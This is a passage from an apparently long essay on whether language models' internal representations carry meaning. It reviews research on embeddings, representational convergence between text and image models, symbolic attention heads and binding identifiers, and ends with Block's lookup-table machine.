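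The random starting values make the vectors partly arbitrary. Two training runs give the same word different vectors, and a single coordinate usually means nothing by itself. But the distances and angles between vectors can still agree across runs, just as two maps of a country can agree when one is upside down. Researchers who look for structure therefore mostly compare relations between vectors.

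The way a tokeniser cuts up text, unlike the numbers it assigns, determines which units the model learns about. To count the letter n in "unhappiness", a model that receives 359, 71 and 66291 must have learned that the first and third tokens contain one n each. It can learn this only indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and they often do better if they first write the word letter by letter, which gives each letter its own token. The token system does affect the model's behaviour here, but the effect comes from where the text is cut, so renumbering the tokens would not remove it.

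### Models without fixed embeddings

Huang and colleagues also built models with no fixed embeddings. For each training text, they assigned every token a new random vector, which stayed the same throughout that text. Such a model has to give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", because the two strings have the same pattern of repetitions. They call this property lexinvariance.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how prediction is still possible using a language with only two sentences, "babbbb" and "ababab". A lexinvariant model that has read "aba" can't tell whether it is reading the second sentence or the first with its letters exchanged, so it gives a and b equal chances. Once it has read "abab", only the second sentence fits, and the next letter must be a. They prove that for any language, given a long enough text, the average prediction of an ideal lexinvariant model comes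 as close as we like to that of a model that knows the symbols. The length required grows roughly in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

They then trained transformers with 150 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 130 characters. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. After 511 characters, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly because few tokens repeat in such a short text.

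A lexinvariant model can't distinguish English from English in a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to read the original letters from the model's internal activity. Near the end of each text, the cipher key recovered by the probe was 99.6% correct on average, so the model's activity had come to represent the role of each unfamiliar symbol.

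This is strong evidence that fixed symbols are unnecessary, but the model did not learn English from a single text. It had already learned the regularities of the language from a very large collection, so it was like someone solving a cryptogram in a language she knows. It also recovered only each letter's role among other letters, and letters don't refer to anything. Harnad's learner with a Chinese dictionary needs more than this. However, lexinvariant models reached about four times the accuracy of standard ones on artificial tasks with made-up symbols, which suggests that fixed embeddings can hurt performance when a symbol's meaning depends entirely on the context. Huang and colleagues stress that complete lexinvariance is far too strong a requirement for most practical purposes.

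### Colours, places and dates

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain how relations in data can turn into distances between vectors. They consider an idealised network that sees two observations and must judge whether they occurred close together. The best such network gives observations a and b vectors whose product is, apart from a constant,

v(a) · v(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

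The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose "orange" occurs in 1% of passages and "red" in 2%. By chance, both would occur in 0.02% of passages. If they occur together in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so the two vectors should point in similar directions. A language model is trained on a different task, so the formula only suggests what we might find inside one.

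Colours are a good test because people's judgements of which colours look alike are well known. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colour terms inside text-only models with distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception. The two arrangements corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result with other language models. They also counted which colours occur near each other in a collection of small photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement without words.

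Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model can use such an arrangement. They showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, then asked it to name the colours of other codes. The largest version could often do this, and still could to some extent after Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which made every code unconventional but preserved the relations between colours. When they reassigned the codes at random, it did badly. Memory of the usual codes can't explain success with rotated ones, so the model must have relied partly on how the colours relate.

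In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of nearly 40,000 places to Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For places the probe had not seen, predictions from the largest model's activity explained about 91% of the variation in the coordinates. For places within New York City, the figure was only about 46%. Probes for dates also worked, including one for when historical figures died. When whole countries were left out of its training data, the location probe became less accurate but still did better than chance. This suggests that the probe had supplied some of the geography itself by learning where each country lies.

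In *More than Correlation*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use spatial information by altering it inside two smaller models. The changes affected the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a geographical task. This supports the claim that these models have spatial representations. It doesn't show that they consult anything like a map, and they may use the same information for some tasks and not others.

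### What different languages share

The words "small", "petit" and "小" have unrelated token numbers. A model could handle them with a separate mechanism for each language, or connect all three to a single representation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which internal features contributed to the answers. Here, a feature is a pattern of activity, isolated by their software, that tends to respond to one identifiable thing.

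The three languages shared much of the path. Features for smallness and for opposites combined to activate features for largeness, and language-specific features selected the word. The researchers then intervened on each part. When they replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave a word like "little" in the language of the question. When they replaced "small" with "hot", the model gave the word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These results are what we would expect if the three languages share the mechanism.

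The same team found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Not all features are shared, and English seems to be the model's default. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clean result for "small" may not be typical.

### An experiment on grounding

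In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the same word two unrelated token numbers. They used transcripts of conversations with small children that included annotators' descriptions of the scene. The word "book" was one token in a description and a different token in speech. The model could connect the two only by learning that what people talk about often depends on what is around them.

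To test for the connection, the researchers wrote a scene in which a child asks for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". They measured how surprising the spoken token "book" was to the model as the next word, and compared this with a scene in which the child had asked for a toy. The surprisal of a word w in a context c is

s(w | c) = −log P(w | c)

so a less probable word has a higher surprisal. They did this for 100 nouns with ten contexts each, using each of the other 99 nouns as the mismatch. Over the course of training, the right scene made the right word less and less surprising. This happened in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer kind of network, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size.

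Wu and colleagues also counted how often each pair of tokens occurred in the same stretch of training text. At first these counts predicted fairly well which words the model had connected. Later the connection kept getting stronger while the counts explained less of it. Co-occurrence alone therefore can't explain the connection, though the model may still have relied on more complicated statistics of the text.

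They then identified what they call aggregate heads, attention heads that carry information from the object in the scene to the position where the model predicts the word. They switched these heads off. As a control, they instead switched off the same number of other heads, chosen at random. In a second version, they replaced the description of the scene with an image. A separate network, trained only on images, turned the image into vectors for the language model.

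| Heads switched off | Surprisal with scene descriptions | Surprisal with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 7.69 |
| Random heads | 4.76 | 8.11 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 8.96 |

The figures come from the last training stage the researchers tested in each version. With scene descriptions, only switching off the aggregate heads caused damage. Switching off random heads also caused damage in the image version, perhaps because the researchers switched off about 34 heads at a time instead of about seven.

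Wu and colleagues present the results as evidence that grounding can emerge without any training for it. The first version can't show grounding in Harnad's sense, because the scene description is also text, so the experiment connects symbols with other symbols. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be seen as a study of "symbol binding". The version with images comes closer, since the vectors carry information from a photograph of the thing. Whether that is enough for reference depends on which of the theories of meaning discussed earlier one accepts. The researchers also found heads that behave similarly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not test them systematically.

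### Do different models converge?

If a model's organisation comes from relations in the data, models that learn about the same world might end up with similar organisations. Huh and colleagues claim that they do, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of real things. They compare text and images to the shadows, and hypothesise that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind them.

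To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues took images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the k images nearest to its image in the vision model and the k captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and checked how many of the neighbours were the same:

overlap = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues set k to 10, so if the two models agree on two of the ten neighbours for every pair, the overlap is 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, compared with the 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand pairs. They left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

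Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why models might converge: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to produce simple solutions. They also argue mathematically that if text and images both determined the underlying events completely, things would occur together equally often in both, and the idealised networks would learn the same similarities. They concede that this condition fails in reality. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

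Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found stronger agreement between models that all learned from text. They trained a program to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's without showing it the same text encoded by both, so it had to rely on the overall shape of the two collections of vectors. When it translated a text's vector from the model GTR, the nearest of 8,192 vectors from another model, Granite, was the one for the same text 99% of the time. Without translation, the match was no better than chance.

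Some of Jha and colleagues' other successes are weaker evidence, because three of the models they tested derive from Google's BERT and had vectors that already matched almost perfectly without translation. On medical records, which are very different from the questions and encyclopaedia articles used in training, accuracy for some pairs of models fell to between 1% and 14%. The researchers also had to pick the best of several training runs, because the procedure was unstable. Even so, such a program could not translate between two collections of vectors with unrelated shapes.

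### The dispute over the measurements

The claim about text and images has attracted more criticism. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities within one model with those within another. Its score for two unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of coordinates per vector. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, so some will score high by chance.

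Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has a wrong one, and to repeat the whole analysis many times. They find the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score s so that τ becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With τ at 0.3, the correction reduces a score of 0.4 to about 0.14. After correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

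In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question comparing models by their nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the collection has no closer match. Among millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and still compared the 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, agreement between text and images held steady.

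Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. They also tested 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, but they partly did on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

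The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argues that these studies reach different conclusions partly because some apply stricter criteria than others. Two models can give every item the same neighbours but at different distances. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for the best-matching layer can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider convergence on distances an open question. They rightly attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the k nearest neighbours covering ever shorter distances, but Koepke and colleagues intended the test to become finer in this way, and models of the same kind did far better on it.

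*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that, because coordinates are arbitrary, we have to decide which changes to a set of vectors leave it "the same". If we allow any linear transformation, almost any two models can count as equivalent on a small sample, but hardly any will if we require identical distances.

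Similarity can also arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reported an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained transformer passes on much of its input, so two of them may agree simply because they receive the same texts. This is a good reason to distrust a high score between two language models, but it is less of a problem when comparing text models with image models, because they receive different inputs.

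None of these critics claims that trained models are organised at random. Even on the least favourable reading, text and image models share broad categories, and models trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely. That is enough to reject the idea that a language model's internal organisation is as arbitrary as its token numbers, but not enough to establish the Platonic conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which defends a more modest claim about alignment, objects that Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation that models could converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't determine what the structure is about. Two models could agree because they have learned the same accidental correlations.

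### Good outputs from disordered networks

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring good organisation from good results. Their paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

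The bred network and the trained network draw one of the pictures, a skull, almost identically, but they work differently inside. In the bred network, changing a single connection could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it computes related parts separately, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same defect and that it limits how well they generalise and create.

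The experiment proves that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation, but it is weak evidence about language models. Each trained network had to reproduce only one image, so representing a mouth as something that can open would not have improved its output. A language model has to continue billions of different passages, and reusing one mechanism for many of them helps. If Huh and colleagues are right that more tasks leave fewer workable solutions, we should expect the most disorder in a network with one task. The bred networks were also produced in an unusual way, because people had selected their ancestors for pictures that varied in interesting ways. Kumar and colleagues present the extension of their findings to large models as a hypothesis.

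Measures of convergence can't show whether a network is fractured, because they compare the vectors networks produce and ignore how they compute them. Two fractured networks could have the same neighbours for every item. The experiment with "small", "petit" and "小" is a better test. Three separate mechanisms for opposites would have been a clear case of fracture, but Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly used one mechanism for all three languages. The same model might still have several unconnected mechanisms for some other ability, and nobody could tell from its correct answers.

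## How networks apply a rule to new symbols

Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared mechanism for opposites handles words whose uses the model has learned from a great deal of text. But a rule such as "swap the two members of a pair" has to work for symbols with nothing in common, including symbols that have never appeared in those positions before. Marcus's small networks failed at this when they had to copy odd numbers after training only on even ones. Newer experiments show how some language models apply rules to new symbols, and what kind of training data leads a network to learn a rule rather than a shortcut.

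### A task with meaningless tokens

Suppose a model reads three lines: "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and the unfinished "ks ixe". The right continuation is "ks", because the third item repeats the first in both complete lines, a pattern called ABA. If the complete lines had been "iac ilege ilege" and "ptest yi yi", the pattern would be ABB and the right continuation would be "ixe".

The example comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They drew the tokens at random from each model's vocabulary and never used the same token in two lines of one prompt. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on similar patterns and took the results as evidence that human minds process symbols.

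A model can't solve this task from word statistics. The unfinished line is "ks ixe" under both rules, so how often "ks" occurs, or what it usually occurs near, can't favour the right answer. Any token may be the A in one prompt and the B in the next. The induction heads found in many language models can't solve it by simple copying either, because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it, and neither "ks" nor "ixe" occurs earlier in the prompt. The only useful evidence is whether the third item of a complete line matches the first or the second. The model has to detect that relation and apply it to two new tokens. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right answer 95% of the time after two complete lines.

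### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues argue that the model solves the task in three stages, with different attention heads for each.

Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value the head passes on mostly describes the matched token's position in the line rather than its identity. The second "iac" therefore gets a label that in effect means "same as the first item", which is the variable A. The second "ptest" gets the same label, although "ptest" and "iac" have nothing else in common.

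Symbolic induction heads work in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. They attend to the last item of each complete line and read its label, A. The model now predicts that an A comes next, but it has not yet determined which token that is.

Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the variable A to find the matching item, "ks", in the unfinished line and copy it as the output token.

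Programmers call this indirection, because the variable points to where the answer is stored rather than containing it. If another token replaces "ks", the retrieval heads find that token instead, and the first two stages work as before.

### Moving a variable from one prompt to another

To test this account, Yang and colleagues needed pairs of prompts with the same tokens but different variables. The first two rows of the table show such a pair, and the last row shows what moving the variable from the second prompt into the first should do.

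| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| The first prompt, with the variable from the second | ABB | ixe |

The two prompts have the same answer, and their complete lines end in the same tokens. If a head carries information about tokens, replacing its output in the first prompt with its output from the second should make no difference. If it carries the variable, the model should apply the second prompt's rule, ABB, to the first prompt's "ks ixe" and become more likely to answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the tokens of the unfinished line.

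They measured the effect of each replacement by

s = [f*(ixe) − f*(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

where f is the score the model gives a token before the replacement and f* is the score afterwards. Suppose "ks" scores 9 and "ixe" 4 before, and 8 and 6 afterwards. (These numbers are invented.) The difference between them changes from −5 to −2, so s is 3. A relatively small number of heads had effects clearly above zero, and they appeared in the predicted order of layers. But s can be positive without any change in the model's answer, as in this example, where "ks" still wins. The test shows that these heads push the answer in the predicted direction, not that any one of them controls it.

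The researchers therefore also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop. The two tests are good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task and uses them roughly as described.

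Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When shown ten complete lines, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost always right, and all had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

The same three stages appeared in two other tasks. In one, the model had to continue a pattern of letters such as "i j k". The other used analogies between words, such as "rich" is to "poor" as "energetic" is to "idle". But the heads involved were not always the same. For word analogies, a head's importance for one relation poorly predicted its importance for another, and some of the correlations were negative. The models seem to have learned several mechanisms of similar design rather than a single component that can carry out every rule.

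### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Retrieval heads can use A as a pointer only if the model has connected A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that models make this connection in much the way that *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes. Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand.

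Feng and Steinhardt argue that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a vector that it adds to the activity for both members of the pair:

activity at Bob = vector for Bob + name identifier 2

activity at Thailand = vector for Thailand + country identifier 2

Alice and France each get an identifier vector numbered 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose identifier is paired with Bob's. The identifiers depend on the pair's number, not on its members, so the same two vectors could connect Carol with Peru.

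If this account is right, subtracting identifier 2 from Thailand and adding identifier 1, and doing the reverse for France, should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, exchanging the countries' identifiers reduced accuracy on the original pairs from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' identifiers had the same effect. Exchanging both should restore the original pairs, and accuracy did return to at least 97%, which damage to the model alone could not explain. Using random vectors of the same length instead made almost no difference.

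Smolensky needed multiplication because he stored a whole sentence in one pattern. Addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. The model adds Bob's identifier only at Bob's position, so the identifiers for Bob and Alice are never summed together.

The identifiers also partly carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took identifiers from a task about coloured shapes and used them to connect three people with three countries. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing. Identifiers from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The mechanism was clearer in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model connected things differently.

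*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks of this kind. Looking something up by its position among the pairs worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text, but was unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with two other mechanisms that gave sharper signals. In this respect, language models differ from a classical symbol system such as a programming language, which looks up the fifth of ten variables as reliably as the first.

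### Training networks from scratch

These studies describe finished models, so they can't show why the mechanisms developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the data. Each prompt had one complete line followed by one unfinished line. For example, the answer to "tok7 tok30 tok7 tok12 tok41" is "tok12". Most of the networks used the design of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

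The trained networks had symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. After identifying the rule, they applied it by gradually transforming the activity at the last position. Probes showed that early layers represented which token of the unfinished line was A and which was B, while later layers represented which of the two was the answer. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about how a network represents the rule, and less about how large models apply it.

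To measure whether a network had a general variable for A and B, Li and Webb tried to exchange the two. They recorded the activity at the third token of the complete line, which is where the patterns diverge. For each layer ℓ, let a(ℓ) be the average of this activity over many ABA prompts, and b(ℓ) the average over ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Since the tokens are the same, they cancel out, and the difference between the averages reflects only the rule. In a new ABA prompt, Li and Webb then changed the activity z(ℓ) at the third token, in every layer at once:

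z(ℓ) ← z(ℓ) − a(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

For ABB prompts they exchanged a and b. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. In the example above, the answer must change from "tok12" to "tok41". This is stricter than the score s, because merely shifting toward the new answer doesn't count.

| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
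|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached its target accuracy of 95%. The experiments also differ in other settings, including the size of the training set, so the flip rates can be compared only within a row. In the vocabulary experiment, the flip rate was still 5% with 100 tokens, so most of the change came between 100 and 500 tokens.

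The four rows show different results. The networks with very few training examples learned those examples but did not generalise to new prompts at all, as we would expect from memorisation. The networks with small vocabularies generalised to new prompts, even though they had no variable that the intervention could exchange.

### High scores that depend on familiar roles

The experiment with tied roles is the most relevant to interpreting a good test score. In its most extreme version, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A network can then succeed without comparing any tokens. If "tok7" is always an A, then "tok7" in third place is enough to show that the pattern is ABA, and the network can copy the first token of the unfinished line.

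On new prompts that kept to these roles, every network scored near the maximum. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A were now B. The rule stayed the same, so "tok30 tok7 tok7 tok41 tok12" is still an ABB pattern with the answer "tok12". A network that treats "tok7" as a sign of ABA will answer "tok41". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules failed this test when every token had been tied to one role, but passed when none had been.

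With a larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test even when every token had been tied to a single role. They learned the rule even though the shortcut would have given a perfect score in training. This is probably because the shortcut requires a separate fact about every token, while one comparison between positions works for all of them. Learning the separate facts is easy with 100 tokens, but the comparison is the simpler solution when there are thousands.

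Li and Webb also kept training the networks with small vocabularies long after their accuracy had stopped improving, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer network needed about six and a half times as much training to acquire the variable as it had needed to reach high accuracy. Researchers have seen similar delays in networks that learn modular addition, but those networks failed on new problems until the change came. Li and Webb's networks were accurate on new prompts both before and after the change, so someone who looked only at test scores would have missed it.

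Li and Webb say that the earlier solution relies on simple statistics about single tokens. That fits the networks whose tokens were tied to roles. It seems to fit less well when any token can fill either role, because a single token then gives no information about the rule, and a network that gets new prompts right must be comparing tokens somehow. It may learn a separate comparison for each of its 50 tokens. An average over many tokens would then miss the rule, and the flip rate would be low. In that case, a low flip rate would show that the network has no common variable, but the network could still have a rule.

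A network's size, as well as the amount of data, can affect which solution it learns first. A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate on the vocabulary of 50 tokens, but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical solution.

### Networks without attention

Transformers have several features that might help them handle variables: they use the same weights at every position, they separate which tokens an attention head selects from what it copies, and they compare vectors by multiplying them. Li and Webb removed or weakened these features one at a time in networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Two of the altered transformers still had flip rates of 100%, and the third, which no longer compared tokens by multiplication, averaged about 90%.

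They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network with no attention heads. It receives the vectors for all the tokens as one long list, which it passes through a stack of layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five training runs. Like the transformers, it failed the reversed test with a small vocabulary and tied roles, and passed it with a large vocabulary. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

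This result is striking because Marcus's networks were of the same general kind. The reversed test resembles his, since tokens appear in roles they never had in training. But Li and Webb's perceptron looks up every token in the same embedding table, whatever its position, and uses that table again to produce the answer. What it learns about "tok7" in the first position therefore helps it with "tok7" in the second. Marcus's network lacked this advantage because it shared no weights in this way. Li and Webb's results show that attention is unnecessary for a task of this size, but not that the design of a network is irrelevant.

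The researchers repeated the main experiments on a task that required a network to connect names with attributes, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". When any token could be a name or an attribute, exchanging the binding identifiers produced the other person's attribute in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token had always been a name or always an attribute. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it was 23%. The perceptron again matched the transformer, at 100%.

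Some networks learn which tokens go with which roles, as critics describe, while others learn a rule that applies to any token, as defenders describe. Both solutions can occur in networks with the same design. In these small networks, diverse data made the rule more likely. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, similarly found that a model with only two layers could learn an abstract template and use it to produce correct output.

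### Are these learned variables symbols?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanisms symbolic because a variable's representation is the same whatever token it stands for, and because it refers to content stored elsewhere. Both are important properties of variables in a computer program, and they explain why the model can handle a token in a role that token has never had.

The first property holds only approximately, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads contain some information about the particular tokens in the prompt. But when Yang and colleagues trained a probe on one set of tokens to tell ABA from ABB, it was over 98% accurate on completely different tokens. Part of the activity therefore represents the rule in the same way for all the tokens tested. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the model probably carries out an "approximate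 version" of the three stages.

Binding identifiers are also approximate in that they vary continuously. Classical symbols are discrete, so a computer can keep a million variables apart without confusing them. Feng and Steinhardt mixed identifiers in different proportions, and the mixtures often worked as new identifiers. But when two identifiers were too similar, the model confused the pairs and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

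The tasks are also very simple. A classical system can put one expression inside another, but neither ABA nor ABB requires that. To distinguish the two rules, a network needs to represent only whether the third item in the complete line matches the first or the second. Almost any network that computes and uses this fact would have a high flip rate, including one that we would hardly call a symbol system. The flip rate shows that the fact has a common representation for all tokens, which generalisation to new tokens requires, but it is weaker evidence for symbols in Newell and Simon's full sense.

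People's reasoning isn't perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues suggest that approximate variables might explain why content affects logical reasoning in both people and language models. If so, a definition of "symbolic" that excludes the models might exclude people too. "Learned variables" is a safer description, because it doesn't imply that the rules are exact or that they will work on inputs of any length.

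Yang and colleagues think their results vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that abstract thought needs symbols, but count against the view that the symbols must be innate. In effect, they accept the side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma on which a network succeeds by implementing a symbol system. Li and Webb's perceptron makes that conclusion less certain because nobody yet knows how it represents the rule.

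The result matters more to the four-step argument than the word does. The tokens in these tasks have no meaning, and the networks that generalise best ignore everything about a token except whether it matches another. Because these networks work by form alone, they can apply the rule to tokens in roles those tokens have never had. The experiments are therefore counterexamples to the claim that a system that works by form alone can only reproduce patterns in its training data. They don't show whether a model understands words that do have meanings.

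### From small networks to large models

Comparing the two studies supports the idea that data matters more than design. GPT-2 Small did badly on ABA and ABB patterns and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb trained a network of the same design on those patterns, and it developed such heads, so the design can produce them. However, GPT-2 Small also had to learn English with the same number of parameters, so it may have had less capacity to spare.

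It is less clear how far the results apply to today's leading models. Yang and colleagues' tests need access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers generally lack for commercial systems. The models they examined also date from 2024 or earlier. The larger open models had the mechanisms, and it would be surprising if more capable transformers had lost them. But Li and Webb say they don't know how the shift from statistics to variables happens in large models, which learn from mixed data and then undergo further stages of training.

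Their findings suggest what to expect from large models, whose training text is far more diverse than a list of 10,000 tokens, but not equally diverse everywhere. Computer code uses almost any word as a variable name, which should favour general rules. In text about animals, lions chase gazelles and gazelles hardly ever chase lions, so these words resemble Li and Webb's tokens tied to one role. A model could have a variable for whoever does the chasing and still be biased towards the lion when a story says the gazelle did the chasing. Sentences in which the lion does the chasing can't show whether the model is using the variable or the association between lions and chasing.

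## Learned algorithms, rules of thumb and models of the world

A model that correctly says which animal did the chasing may have stored the answer, combined several rough rules, or followed a procedure that works for every sentence of that kind. These possibilities apply to any correct answer a network gives, and each leads to a different expectation about its next answer. A stored answer helps only if the same question comes up again. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, works in many cases but not all. An algorithm gives the right answer for every input within some range.

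### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. If conversations have a fixed maximum length, there are only finitely many sensible ones, so programmers could in principle list them all in advance. The machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

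Beckmann and Queloz observe that people who think language models only match superficial patterns in effect treat them as approximations of Block's machine. Simple arithmetic rules out the literal version of this idea. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts that are 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Most possible twenty-token prompts would be gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible prompts. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ stretches of that length, so a model that responds sensibly to most of these prompts must be responding to many that were not in its training text.

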